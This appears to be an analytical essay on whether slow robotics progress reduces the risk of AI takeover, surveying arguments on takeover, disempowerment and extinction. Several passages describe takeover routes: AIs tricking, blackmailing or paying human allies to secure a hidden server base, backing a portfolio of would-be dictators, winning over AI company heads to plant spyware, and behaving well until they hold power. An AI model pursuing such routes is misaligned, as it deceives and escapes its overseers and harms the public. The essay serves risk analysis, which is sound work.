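# Does slow progress in robotics reduce the risk of AI takeover if AI could disempower people without physical force?

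## What robots would be needed for

AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which artificial intelligence (AI) systems seize power and humanity loses it. Experts disagree about whether it deserves any worry. The computer scientists Yann LeCun, Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton shared the 2018 Turing Award for the work behind modern AI. LeCun has called the idea of an existential threat from AI "preposterously ridiculous", while Bengio and Hinton take the threat seriously. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the philosopher Adam Bales (2024) notes this split and explains the reasoning behind the worry. Some AI systems will probably pursue goals. Money, computers and influence help with almost any goal, so these systems might try to acquire a lot of them, and nobody yet knows how to ensure their goals include respect for people. Bales doubts parts of this argument and guesses that AI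 will not seek power insatiably, but he thinks it is worth asking what would follow if it did.

One reason for calm leaves motives aside and looks at means. An AI system is software running on chips in a building. It can write, calculate and send instructions, but it cannot turn a wrench or carry a rifle unless it has a machine that can. So takeover would have to wait for robots, and good robots are a long way off. This is the robotics bottleneck argument. Written out as premises and a conclusion, it goes:

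1. Control of the world needs physical labour. Someone or something has to run the power stations, drive the lorries, dig up the ore and, if it comes to a fight, do the fighting.
2. AI systems have no bodies of their own.
3. Robots that could do this labour, in large enough numbers, are far off.
4. Therefore AI takeover is far off.

The journalist Timothy B. Lee defends the third premise in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a published conversation with Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluation organisation METR. They discuss how software can spread quickly, whereas anything in the physical world takes capital, factories, repair crews and often a regulator's approval. Lee does not think today's humanoid robots are anywhere close to replacing people, and he expects a long wait between the first good prototype and robots "all over the place". The economics writer Noah Smith similarly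 argues in Noahpinion's *Updated thoughts on AI risk* that robotics is still rudimentary and that AI will need people as its agents in the physical world for years.

Neither writer goes as far as the conclusion, though. Both discuss when AI could do without people altogether, not when it could take power over them. The argument also has a gap. The first premise establishes only that somebody must do physical work, and billions of people already do it. The conclusion needs the further premise that an AI could not get enough people to do this work on its behalf for long enough.

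In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, disputes several of these steps. He calls AI's lack of a body the "best possible counterargument" to the claim that very capable AI could take over the world, but replies that an AI could take control of existing machines, such as self-driving cars, and could speed up the development of new ones. He is also unsure whether control requires physical presence at all, as the counterargument assumes, because people already do a great deal on behalf of others they have never met.

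### Disempowerment and extinction

Whether AI takeover would require robots depends on what "takeover" means. Bales uses the word narrowly, for cases where AI systems actively seize power and disempower humanity in doing so. This excludes cases where a group of people uses AI to seize power for themselves, or where AI has made the world too complicated for anyone to steer.

AI systems could gain power without people losing any. In Bales's example, a researcher who cures cancer gets rich while everybody else gets healthier. Anyone who claims that AI would disempower people therefore has to specify what people would lose, and Bales distinguishes three possible losses. *Domination* means that AI systems hold illegitimate power to get people to do things they would not otherwise do. *Incapacitation* means that people can no longer build decent lives for themselves, with food, shelter, company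 and some purpose. *Disenfranchisement* means that humanity loses its influence over the decisions that shape civilisation.

An AI system that became wealthy and hired people might leave its employees' daily lives intact, or even improve them, while taking over more and more of the decisions that matter. Whether it would also dominate those employees depends on which account of domination one accepts. On one account, power over people is domination unless the holder uses it in order to benefit them, so an AI that paid good wages purely for its own ends would dominate its employees. On another, it would not dominate them if they did in fact benefit.

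From here on, disempowerment means humanity's lasting loss of the ability to shape its own future, whether or not people die. It is closest to Bales's disenfranchisement but differs in two ways, one of which is how it treats persuasion. Bales does not count it as disenfranchisement when AI systems steer civilisation by moulding people's beliefs and preferences, though it raises similar issues. Here it counts as disempowerment if the effect lasts, because people who vote in every election, but vote as an AI has led them to, have lost the ability to shape their future.

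The other difference is the word "lasting". People often delegate decisions and take them back when they are unhappy with the results. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, reserve "permanent human disempowerment" for cases where humanity loses both its influence over civilisation's long-term course and any realistic means of regaining it. Dependence on machines alone does not meet that standard, nor does a temporary interruption of control. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) similarly defines control, at the scale of humanity, as the collective capacity to set and *reset* goals, so people have not lost control as long as they can still change course.

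People could be disempowered in this sense without a takeover. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) describes how they could lose their influence as AI replaces them across society, even if no AI plans it.

Extinction is a separate outcome from disempowerment. It would normally bring disempowerment with it, although Bales allows one odd exception, in which AI systems carry out a plan that humanity left behind. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that people could lose their influence for good and still be numerous, healthy and prosperous. Disempowerment would make extinction more likely, because people who care whether humanity continues currently make many decisions, and they would lose that power. But someone who argues that AI could kill everyone has more to explain than someone who argues that AI could rule, because people live all over the planet in very different circumstances, and some would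 adapt to disasters that destroyed every government.

### The non-physical route and the human proxy

A *non-physical route* is a way for AI to disempower people through persuasion, money or institutional position, without AI-controlled machines using force. Such a route still involves plenty of physical work, which people do.

A *human proxy* is a person who acts in the physical world or holds office on an AI's behalf, knowingly or not. Cotra describes proxies who know they are working for an AI. They wear head-mounted cameras and earpieces and do unskilled physical jobs while an AI that has all the expertise directs them. An electrician who takes a contract from an online company without ever learning that an AI runs it is also a proxy, as is a minister who signs whatever an AI adviser drafts. Amodei mentions manipulation and payment as ways an AI could recruit proxies.

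People disagree about whether force used by humans on an AI's behalf, such as soldiers following its orders, counts as non-physical. Here it does, and only force used by AI-controlled machines counts as physical.

Bales takes seriously the possibility that AI could disempower people without physical force, but sees that it makes the case for disempowerment harder to argue. Critics of the Bretton Woods institutions (the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank) and of China's Belt and Road lending have long complained that finance can be used to wield power over other countries. Perhaps AI systems could likewise use "economic levers and social manipulation" to get power over people. But countries often trade with each other because war is expensive and risky, and both sides can gain from trade. Someone who thinks AI would disempower people by dealing with them instead of attacking them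 therefore has to explain why the dealing would not end as ordinary trade does, with both parties still running their own affairs.

### Gaining control, keeping it, surviving and killing

An AI might need robots to gain control, keep control, survive without people, or kill everyone. The word "takeover" covers all four in the robotics bottleneck argument, but a shortage of robots would affect them very differently.

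**Gaining control.** Suppose a president relies on an AI adviser for every senior appointment, and the adviser recommends candidates who will also rely on it. After some years, the AI would control the government without having used any robots. A shortage of robots would rule out conquest by a robot army but would not prevent this kind of takeover. Whether such a takeover is realistic depends on how well AI can persuade and plan, which has little to do with robotics.

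**Keeping control.** If the workers at the power stations supplying that AI's data centres walked out, the AI could replace them with robots if it had enough. Otherwise it would have to win them back, find other people to do their jobs, or lose its electricity. A shortage of robots could therefore stop an AI from keeping control, if enough people refused to work at the same time. Opinions differ on whether they would. Lee thinks an AI could in principle run an entire society through people wearing earpieces, a decade or more before robots could do everything people do at a reasonable cost, but doubts people would put up with it. Cotra, in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, finds it plausible that AI systems could keep "robust control" while still depending on people for key physical tasks.

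Bales observes that the usefulness of human work gives an AI a reason to want power over people. A system that could do everything better by itself would gain little from commanding them, but one strong enough to seize power would gain a lot if it still had weaknesses that made human labour valuable. Slow progress in robotics could leave an AI in that position.

**Surviving without people.** If a plague killed everyone tomorrow, the power stations would run until something broke, and then the data centres would lose power. To survive, AI would have to be what Cotra calls self-sufficient, able to maintain and multiply itself without human help. A shortage of robots comes closer to preventing this than any of the other three purposes. Smith argues that an AI would have to control the whole chain of its own production, from mines to chip factories to robot factories, before it could "safely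 dispense with humanity". Cotra allows that a very advanced AI might do without ordinary robots by designing tiny self-replicating machines.

**Killing everyone.** Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, led a study of how an AI might cause human extinction. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, he considers a disease that kills 99.99 percent of people. More than 800,000 would survive, and a few thousand could eventually restore the species. To kill the survivors, an AI would need a way to reach communities that had isolated themselves, when its human helpers were dead, dying or no longer willing to help. A shortage of robots could well prevent that last step, but billions of people would already have died.

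Vermeer's team concluded that an AI would need four things to cause extinction: the objective of doing so, control over the physical systems that pose the threat, the ability to persuade people to help while hiding its actions, and the ability to keep operating without human support. The team included the fourth because society would collapse before the last people died, and the AI would have to keep acting after the collapse. Even an AI indifferent to its own survival would face this obstacle. Cotra gives a different reason why an AI would need to be able to operate without people, which is that killing everyone too early would destroy the AI too. That would deter only an AI whose goals required it to continue existing.

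The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that works on threats to humanity's survival, objects that the RAND team used the wrong threshold. Its reply, *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, cites the German bombing of Rotterdam in 1940. By its figures, the raid killed 1,150 people and the Netherlands, a country of nine million, surrendered, which is about one death for every 8,000 people. Conquerors seldom need to kill their subjects, and an AI that had gained control could cause extinction later, by any means and over any length of time. This is a good reason to treat gaining control separately from killing everyone, but it doesn't show that an AI could gain control without soldiers or robots, since Germany had an army in the country at the time. An AI without robots would have to recruit human soldiers or manage without any.

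There are three main views on whether slow progress in robotics reduces the risk of AI takeover, and they differ largely over what an AI would need robots for. Some people think it reduces the risk because an AI without robots could not take control of the world, or could not keep control if the people whose work it needed resisted. Others think it does not, because an AI could gain control through persuasion, money and positions of authority while people went on doing the physical work. A third view is that it reduces only the risk of extinction, because an AI that still needed people would have a reason to keep them alive but could still rule them.

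## The case that slow robotics reassures

Timothy B. Lee has written about self-driving cars and delivery robots for years, and he has come to expect that such things "always take longer than you think they will". In his conversation with Cotra, he argues from this experience that AI will keep needing people for decades. He does not himself conclude that takeover is far off, but defenders of the robotics bottleneck argument can build on his reasons, with a few additions, to argue that slow robotics is reassuring even if an AI uses no force.

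### Why Lee expects a long wait

Around 2020 Lee visited George Mason University in Virginia to see Starship Technologies' delivery robots, which were boxes on wheels that carried lunch along the pavement at four miles an hour. They seemed to work very well, and he wrote an article suggesting that they would soon be everywhere. Six years later the company was far bigger, but its robots were not everywhere. Lee isn't sure exactly why. He doubts that the hardware needed a major breakthrough. He guesses that the robots needed more engineering to make them reliable and easy to repair, that people had to maintain them, and that delivering lunches didn't earn much.

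King (2026) reported in *Delivery Robots Abandon College Campuses Like A Failed Military Occupation* that Starship Technologies was pulling out of more than 60 campuses in June and sending its 1,200 robots to cities. Starship Technologies (2026) presented the move as a shift towards supermarket chains and hot food. A fleet of 1,200 is small for a simple machine that first reached George Mason University in 2019.

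Lee's other example is Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company. About ten years ago, its software handled 99 percent of driving situations correctly, and observers wrongly thought they could predict when it would reach 99.99 percent. The technology now basically works, but Lee expects Waymo will still need years to build the cars and win regulators' approval before most taxis are driverless.

Recent figures support him only in part. *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (DiMauro, 2026) put the fleet at about 4,000 vehicles in October 2026 and reported a plan for 20,000 by the end of 2027. If Waymo manages that, its fleet will double roughly every six months, which is not slow. The expansion will also require human teleoperators, according to *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf). And *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard,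 2026) found that Waymo's cars carry no passenger for nearly half the miles they drive in the state. Waymo is good evidence that a working demonstration can come decades before a business, but much weaker evidence that growth stays slow once it starts.

Lee does not think growth has started for humanoid robots that could stand in for people. He expects it to take 10 to 20 years to go from a fully capable prototype to hundreds of millions of cheap, durable copies. Cotra asked whether one could simply project the trend forward once production was doubling every year. Lee agreed that manufacturing costs fall predictably as output grows, but said repairs are a separate problem. If a motor in a robot's elbow wears out after a week and the robot has to go back to the factory, it won't be worth buying. A human body can work for decades and can heal injuries such as a cut finger.

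He also doubts that robots' hands are good enough, partly, he thinks, because of Rodney Brooks, a roboticist whose companies built the Roomba vacuum cleaner. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, Brooks describes a video from a Swedish laboratory in which a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. With her fingertips anaesthetised, she needs four times as long. The humanoid makers Tesla and Figure hope their robots will learn manual skills from videos of people at work, much as language models learned from text. Brooks replies that engineers already knew how to record and transmit text, sound and images, but nobody has a comparable way to record touch, so the videos leave out much of what the robots would have to learn. He thinks the first profitable humanoid with even minimal dexterity is more than ten years away. In *Five new technology predictions for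 the next decade*, he expects the dexterity of robots in use to "remain pathetic compared to human hands beyond 2036".

This helps the robotics bottleneck argument less than it seems to. Brooks, whose current company sells wheeled warehouse robots, expects that within fifteen years there will be plenty of robots with wheels, grippers and perhaps three arms doing specialised jobs. Lee himself grants that cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could do most tasks if people redesigned the world's machines to have "bigger knobs or something".

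His stronger point is that automating most of a job still leaves work for people. A robot fixed to a factory floor can do 90 percent of a task if a person sets a box of parts beside it, and this is cheaper than building a robot that can walk over and fetch the box. Lee expects companies to automate 95 or 99 percent of a job, hire somebody for the rest, and then expand the whole operation. Demand for manual workers could therefore hold up while automation spreads. Ryan Julian, who worked on robotics at Google DeepMind, similarly says in ChinaTalk's *Why Robots are Coming* that full replacement of labour is far less likely than "human-robot synergy".

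Lorry drivers do many tasks that a self-steering lorry does not. *AI as Normal Technology*, by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute, quotes Karen Levy's account of these tasks. Drivers keep food at the right temperature, inspect the vehicle twice a day, make repairs, deal with paperwork and often unload the freight.

The work that robots can't do is also scattered. If machines can do every job at a mine in Chile except one awkward one, somebody has to be at that mine to do it. Other people have to climb telephone poles and crawl under buildings to connect cables, and no one can move all these jobs to one town. Lee doesn't know whether the work would take millions of people or hundreds of millions, but he rejects Cotra's suggestion that thousands might be enough.

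Lee's last reason is tacit knowledge, meaning what workers know how to do but have never written down. He imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry vanishes, leaving the machines and textbooks behind. He thinks the rest of humanity might take decades to get the chip factories running again, because thousands of people in Taiwan each know something specific, such as which settings stop a particular machine from going wrong.

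Cotra replies that companies will train AI on this knowledge because automating the work is profitable, and that AI may learn well enough to read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error. Lee accepts that companies will try but wonders how much they would gain, since replacing the staff would save salaries without necessarily making a factory much faster. He says he doesn't know the industry well enough to hold a strong view. The interviewer, Clara Collier, noted that automating the obscure suppliers further up the chain would pay less, which gives companies less reason to do it. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to take over that work, so she and Lee are again disagreeing about robots.

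### Why the wait might help against an AI that uses no force

Suppose an AI has gained great influence over a large country by persuading and paying people. If Lee is right, it still depends on a vast number of people, many of them abroad, who could stop cooperating. It would have to build an enormous number of robots to replace them, which would take factories, mines and permits and would be hard to do unnoticed. Lee calls humanoid robots a "canary in the coal mine" because he would take a rapid rise in their numbers as a sign that people were becoming replaceable. Cotra wants someone to count how many workers the AI supply chain needs and track the number as it shrinks. While that number remained large, governments would have time to investigate, pass laws and shut things down.

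Narayanan and Kapoor make the fullest argument about time, though they discuss AI in general and say little about robots. They argue that an invention changes society only after companies turn it into products and organisations change how they work to use them, which takes decades. Electric motors brought factories little benefit for nearly 40 years, until owners redesigned the buildings around production lines. Learning is also slow where mistakes can do serious harm. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, mastered chess in hours by playing against itself, but self-driving cars took more than two decades because developers could expand trials on real roads only as fast as safety allowed. In a later guide in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they conclude that the long path from a new capability to its effects gives people "many points of leverage".

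Brooks argues even more broadly in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* that software typically takes 20 years or more to spread widely, that hardware takes longer, and that each technology that reshaped the world economy needed over 50 years of use at scale. When a reader suggested that AI might shorten these periods, Brooks answered that people always believe their own time is the exception. His reply is a fair warning against hype, but it doesn't show that no technology could be faster.

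Narayanan and Kapoor's argument applies directly to takeover without physical force. They predict that no organisation will let an AI make consequential decisions until it has performed reliably in lower-stakes work. If they are right, an AI would have to spend years earning trust before it could choose a country's ministers, and people could withdraw that trust at any point. They also doubt that AI will become much better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests.

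Trials of this kind would catch a system that was incompetent or took its instructions too literally. They would be less useful against one that behaved well until it had power and then pursued its own goals. Narayanan and Kapoor recognise this possibility, but they regard deception as an engineering problem and expect AI to help people detect it. They may be right, but slow adoption doesn't show that people can inspect AI systems well enough to do so. In the newsletter, they themselves write that a reader could accept their economic argument, that AI will spread slowly, without accepting their safety argument, that people can control it. They also acknowledge that their whole thesis might be wrong, and think this more likely if AI learns to improve itself.

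### If people do the work willingly

Lee objected that people would not put up with an AI running society by directing them through cameras and earpieces, and he added, "I hope they wouldn't." He accepted that if people were willing, this could in theory work a decade or more before robots could replace them.

This is a large concession, because during that decade only people's unwillingness, rather than slow robotics, would stand in the AI's way. None of Lee's evidence about elbow motors or delivery robots bears on that unwillingness.

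It may also matter that Lee was picturing something so unpleasant. People already wear cameras at work for pay. In his essay on dexterity, Brooks cites a report that Tesla has workers fold T-shirts and pick up objects while wearing helmets and backpacks fitted with five cameras, so that its robots can learn from the recordings. This is far from Lee's scenario, because those workers have a human employer and the cameras don't tell them what to do. But it suggests that people who refused would be objecting to who was in charge rather than to the equipment, and they could do that only if they knew who it was. An electrician who got a job sheet and a fair wage from an ordinary-looking company would see nothing to object to.

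The point about visibility mostly fails as well. A factory turning out millions of robots would attract attention, whereas a company hiring electricians would look ordinary. It would leave contracts and bank records, but somebody would need a reason to examine them.

An AI with willing human workers doesn't have to wait for robots, so a shortage of robots wouldn't delay it. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that organisations are slow to trust AI with important decisions, there would still be some delay. But that delay would be just as long if excellent robots were already available, so it doesn't support the robotics bottleneck argument.

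The argument that work is scattered around the world is stronger. An AI that had captured one government would still depend on others it hadn't captured. It could buy metal from a Chilean mine without controlling the mine or the country, so needing the metal wouldn't stop it from gaining power elsewhere. But Chile's government could ban the export, even if every miner was willing to keep working.

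The argument from tacit knowledge also partly holds. An AI could take over a chip company without having its engineers' knowledge, because they would go on using it whoever gave the orders. But if only a few thousand engineers know how to keep the machines running, the AI could not rely on any willing person with an earpiece. It would need those engineers, and it could not replace them with new recruits if they walked out. They would have this leverage until the AI learned what they know, and Cotra expects companies to pay for it to do so.

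## The case that slow robotics does not reassure

Even an AI with plenty of willing workers would first have to get into a position to direct them. Writers give two different accounts of how that might happen. In one, AI systems set out to take power and get people to act for them. In the other, companies and governments replace people with AI because it does the work better or more cheaply, and people lose their influence along with their jobs, though no AI set out to take power. Writers often conflate the two accounts, but an objection that refutes one may not apply to the other.

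### Takeover through people

Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, argued in 2022 that AI systems without bodies could defeat humanity. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, on his blog Cold Takes, he assumes that the systems want to do this and coordinate with one another, leaving aside why they would want to. He also assumes that each can do anything a skilled person could do working remotely from a computer, but no more.

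They would be dangerous because there would be so many of them. Using estimates from a report by Cotra, Karnofsky supposes that training the first such system takes 10³⁰ calculations and that running one copy takes 10¹⁴ calculations a second. Whoever trained it could use the same computing power to run copies for a total of 10³⁰ ÷ 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years. That is enough to run 300 million copies for one year, a number equal to roughly 6 percent of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money and rent computers for more copies. The inputs are guesses about an AI that he placed around 2036. Either could be wrong by a factor of ten, but even 30 million skilled workers with a single purpose would make a formidable organisation.

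To show why AI might not need bodies to be dangerous, he imagines a huge population of highly skilled people on another planet trying to bring down civilisation using only the internet. Most people would find that alarming, even though none of the attackers could touch anything on Earth.

Because people could switch off the computers that AI systems run on, Karnofsky thinks the systems would need an "AI headquarters", a property where they could run servers without interference. They would get one through human allies. They would trick some of these allies and blackmail others. Some would accept an honest offer, on the grounds that the AIs would probably end up in charge and would treat their friends well. The AIs would give an ally inventions or trading strategies, and the ally would get rich and buy land and servers. The authorities would struggle to spot the danger because, on paper, a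 human would own everything. AI systems could do some of this directly, since nobody has to turn up in person to sign a digital contract or rent a server.

Nothing up to this point requires a robot. But by "defeat" Karnofsky means death, slavery or confinement for everyone, and he explicitly excludes subtle manipulation. So the AIs at the headquarters build factories, robots and drones, develop biological weapons, or hack enough of the world's computers to disable other people's equipment, until they can beat everyone else's armies. If good robots were slow to arrive, an AI following this plan would have to hide for longer, or rely on disease and hacking. Because the scenario ends with AIs that can defeat armies, it does not by itself show that AI could rule without physical force.

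Karnofsky's argument also depends heavily on his premise that the AIs coordinate. *Some thoughts on AI could defeat all of us combined*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that bribing people, deceiving companies and securing servers all at once would take something like a central strategist with a detailed and constantly updated picture of the world. The writer takes AI risk seriously, but asks what it would take for AI to build a picture as good as the US military's, and what alarms it would set off along the way. Karnofsky addresses coordination in a footnote, where he suggests that the AIs could open email accounts and write to each other, but this would not solve the problem of planning.

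He does consider whether AI systems belonging to rival companies and governments would restrain one another. He answers that this wouldn't help if the systems had different goals from people and were willing to work together against them. That is true, but he assumes the systems would be willing to do so, which is in doubt.

### A portfolio of proxies

*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, describes a scenario in which an AI gains an army by gaining control of a government. The AI would choose a number of ambitious people, help each of them towards the leadership of a nation, and put more effort behind those who made progress. The writer calls this a portfolio of human proxies. The evidence that it could work is that people have seized countries without help from AI. Dictators like Stalin did not need robots because they could order their subjects to do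 physical work. Stalin got his atomic bomb by ordering other people to build the reactors.

One could object that even dictators were limited by the people around them. The writer replies that those limits were loose enough, because a ruler who can order factories and weapons can also order whatever would let the AI do without people later.

A harder objection is that seizing power takes luck. Lenin failed for years until a war gave him an opportunity, and most people with similar ambitions never get one. The writer replies that an AI could also wait for a crisis, or help to cause one, and that backing many proxies makes luck matter less. If each proxy had a 1 percent chance of taking over a country and their outcomes were independent, an AI that backed a hundred of them would have a 63 percent chance of at least one success. The outcomes might well not be independent, though, because the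 discovery of one plot could make people everywhere more vigilant.

The dictators are good evidence that one person can come to command a country's physical labour, but much weaker evidence that somebody else can control that person. Germany helped Lenin return to Russia in 1917 in the hope that he would take the country out of the war. He did, but he did not then govern Russia for the Germans. A proxy who commanded an army could use it against the data centre running the AI. The writer expects AI surveillance to help future dictators keep their subordinates in line, but that doesn't explain what would keep the dictator loyal to the AI. The AI would have to make itself indispensable or keep the proxy from ever realising that the AI was in charge.

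The post also describes a shorter route, in which an AI wins over the heads of AI companies. They might be easier to win over than other powerful people because they are inclined to think well of systems they helped to create. Control of such a company would give the AI access to all its users and let it hide spyware in the software that the company's models write.

Some commenters were unconvinced. One argued that persuasion takes more than words, since the cult leader Charles Manson kept his followers with drugs and power games. Another commenter replied that the AI could find a charismatic person and persuade them to help.

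A third commenter asked what an AI would do with its power if it still needed people to run civilisation, and how the result would differ from a chief executive imposing a set of values on everyone. Somebody answered that the AI would convince people it was safe, speed up the deployment of robots and then take over. If so, slow robotics would delay the last step. But if an AI could fix the values everyone lived by, through a chief executive or anyone else, and nobody could change them back, people would have lost the ability to shape their future even before robots were deployed.

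### Gradual disempowerment

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Jan Kulveit and five colleagues argue that markets, cultures and governments mostly serve people, if imperfectly, partly because of deliberate actions such as voting, striking and boycotting. The larger reason, they think, is that these institutions need people to function and so have to keep them alive, educated and reasonably content. Nobody has ever seen a society without this dependence, so it is easy to overlook. The paper describes what could happen as AI removes this dependence.

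In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of the economy, and about 60 percent of output goes to pay for labour. People can buy things mostly because somebody pays them to work. If AI did a growing share of that work, a company that insisted on human staff, or had a person check every decision, would lose business to a rival that didn't. Companies that expected this would spend less on training people, which would leave people even less able to compete. As wages fell, people would buy less, and companies would have less reason to make what people want. Meanwhile, AI systems would take over decisions about hiring, investment and suppliers. Nobody need be poorer at first, since the economy could boom and people could live well on dividends or state payments, but they would make fewer and fewer of the decisions. In a worse version, AI-run businesses would outbid people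 for land and energy until even necessities became hard to afford.

Culture depends on people to spread ideas. An ideology that ruined its believers usually disappeared with them, which limited how harmful ideologies could become. If AI systems write the stories, hold the conversations and pass ideas to one another, a harmful idea can keep spreading without any healthy human believers. People would have reason to join in because AI companions can offer far more patience and affection than most people get from each other. Kulveit and colleagues compare a milder outcome to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose art is in some ways more vibrant than ever, although they have little influence within the states they live in.

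Finally, governments need people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. The paper attributes much of the spread of public education and political rights to this need, and treats oil states as an example of what happens when it weakens. A government funded by oil has less reason to listen to its citizens, as long as it keeps the elite and the army loyal. Taxes on AI companies could have the same effect as oil revenue. AI could also replace the officials and police officers who might refuse an order. Elections could continue while politicians asked AI systems which laws to pass and how to word them.

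Kulveit and colleagues think that using one of these institutions to correct another could backfire. If wages collapsed, the government could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income, but people would then depend on the state for their living when it no longer relied on them for revenue. If the government policed AI-made culture to protect people, it would gain power over what they read and believe. And if voters tried to save jobs by law, AI companies could spend their growing profits on lobbying and advertising, as tobacco companies did for decades, and each victory would leave them with more money for the next campaign.

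People could also lose control because overruling AI would leave them much worse off. 80,000 Hours, a careers advice charity, gives the example of a company board that tries to change direction against the advice of its AI systems. The share price plummets because the AI systems had the better strategy. The directors still hold all their formal powers, but they would hesitate to overrule the AI systems again.

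People could start losing influence well before AI takes over whole jobs. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI assistants, predicts that people will at first compete with teams of humans and AI. If the human members relay judgements that don't reflect their own values, and the teams still win because they work faster, people lose influence while keeping their jobs.

In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, Zvi Mowshowitz calls gradual disempowerment the baseline scenario even if developers succeed in making AI do what its users want. He doubts that humans would survive it for long.

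### Would everyone lose power, or only most people?

Tom Davidson, who studies how AI could help small groups seize power, thinks the economic step doesn't follow. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, he points out that if wages disappear, the income goes to the owners of capital, who are people. AI could invest the money for them. If AI systems started to earn wages, governments could tax those too. Wealth would become extremely concentrated, but humans would still hold it.

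Davidson makes a similar objection about the state. He can believe that ordinary citizens would lose their say, but finds it hard to see how Xi Jinping, Donald Trump and the heads of the AI companies would all lose power too, when truthful AI advisers could warn them. They are few enough to make a deal, and a gradual process would give them time. He guesses that humanity as a whole is about a tenth as likely to lose power to well-behaved AI as to suffer either an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by AI with the wrong goals.

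He also questions whether handing decisions to AI would be bad, given how selfish and incompetent people can be. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* also allows that it may not be bad, since humanity might keep control of what it cares about without directly controlling AI. To keep that control, people would need to be able to take the decisions back.

Kulveit replied to Davidson that someone can formally own something without controlling it. Britain's tax authority is called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, but the king has little say over it, whereas medieval kings could spend what its predecessors collected. Kulveit added that property rights last only while a state enforces them, so owners depend on the state. He also did not accept that cultural influence would follow wealth. He gave the example of anonymous social media accounts whose owners, in India and Pakistan, have almost no economic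 power but influence what Elon Musk thinks.

David Duvenaud, another co-author of the paper, also used the example of kings who became figureheads, in an interview with 80,000 Hours. But a commenter on Davidson's post recalled that Charles I was beheaded after defying Parliament, James II lost his throne, and Louis XVI was guillotined, and that British monarchs then gave up their remaining power peacefully. The equivalent would be AI systems that conquered a few countries and then accepted the surrender of the rest, which is an ordinary takeover. The commenter is right about the history, and it makes kings a poor example of power slipping away unnoticed, though they still show how little a title can mean once the power is gone.

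Davidson's argument depends on AI systems not owning capital. In the LessWrong discussion of the paper, a critic made the same assumption and asked for one plausible story that ended with AI systems in charge instead of shareholders or dictators. A coauthor of the paper replied that this safeguard was the most likely to fail first, because people would start granting AI systems rights. If AI systems could own property, the income Davidson expects to go to people could go to them. The critic still asked what would stop a politician from winning an election by promising to feed people instead of building monuments for AI, and the paper gives no detailed scenario that answers this.

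The economist Tyler Cowen, by contrast, doubts in Marginal Revolution's *Gradual Empowerment?* (2025) that humans were ever in control. He sees no real argument that AI systems would collude against people, least of all American systems with Chinese ones, and he expects "checks and balances forever". His point about collusion is a good objection to Karnofsky's scenario, in which AI systems have to act together. It does not answer Kulveit and colleagues, because AI systems could outcompete people in every market at once without ever cooperating.

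Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that in these scenarios every feedback loop makes matters worse and nobody organises to stop it. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, farm labourers broke threshing machines in the 1830s, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 and demanded rules on the use of AI. Jedlička admits that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived, but he expects larger movements against AI, and also a bloc of people who live off AI and defend it. He thinks the outcome would differ between the United States, China and the European Union, so a global and permanent loss of power is unlikely. Kulveit and colleagues argue that a government with advanced AI might predict unrest and shut it down before it got anywhere.

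### What each argument needs from AI, and from robots

Takeover through people requires AI that can persuade, keep secrets and carry out a long plan against opponents who respond. If experiments showed that AI could barely change anyone's mind, Karnofsky's allies and the portfolio of proxies would both look far-fetched. Gradual disempowerment would be as plausible as before, because it requires only that AI do ordinary work well enough for employers to prefer it.

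Gradual disempowerment and deliberate takeover could also reinforce each other. The author who replied on LessWrong believes that gradual disempowerment would make a takeover more likely, much as a race between developers would. For example, an AI trying to take control of a ministry would have less to do if the ministry already let AI draft its laws.

An AI that gained power through people could leave the physical work to them. But a shortage of robots would slow gradual disempowerment, even though that process is peaceful, because it happens through replacement, and AI without robots can't replace a plumber. Kulveit and colleagues illustrate the fall in wages with a simple model in which the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks to zero. Wages rise at first, then collapse shortly before automation is complete. If robots remained limited, that share would stay well above zero, and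 many people would go on earning wages and paying taxes. Jedlička's protesters would also face human police officers, some of whom might refuse to act against them.

Slow progress in robotics would not stop AI from disempowering people, because much of people's influence comes from work they do at desks, as officials, judges, editors, investors and managers. A country could hand nearly all of that work to AI and still employ millions of electricians. Its government would need them to maintain the power supply, but it might no longer need their taxes, their opinions or their help in running the country.

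## The view that robots matter for extinction but not for control

Some people think slow progress in robotics protects people's lives but not their power. An AI could rule a country while still depending on people such as electricians to keep its computers running, so it would have a reason to keep them alive.

Humans could lose control to AI years before they go extinct. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel introduced Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the forecast *AI 2027*, as someone who thinks AI will probably kill everyone within a few years. Kokotajlo corrected him, saying he doesn't expect everyone to be dead in a couple of years, but he thinks AI systems with the wrong goals will probably be "running the show" by then unless AI companies slow down a lot. The time between losing control and extinction could depend on how long AI still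 needs people for physical work.

### What AI would need in order to outlive people

In *Self-sufficient AI* (2026), Cotra proposed self-sufficiency as a milestone for when AI systems no longer need people. The systems would have to keep copying themselves indefinitely without people, so her definition includes the software, the chips it runs on, the industry that makes and powers those chips, and the robots that build and maintain that industry.

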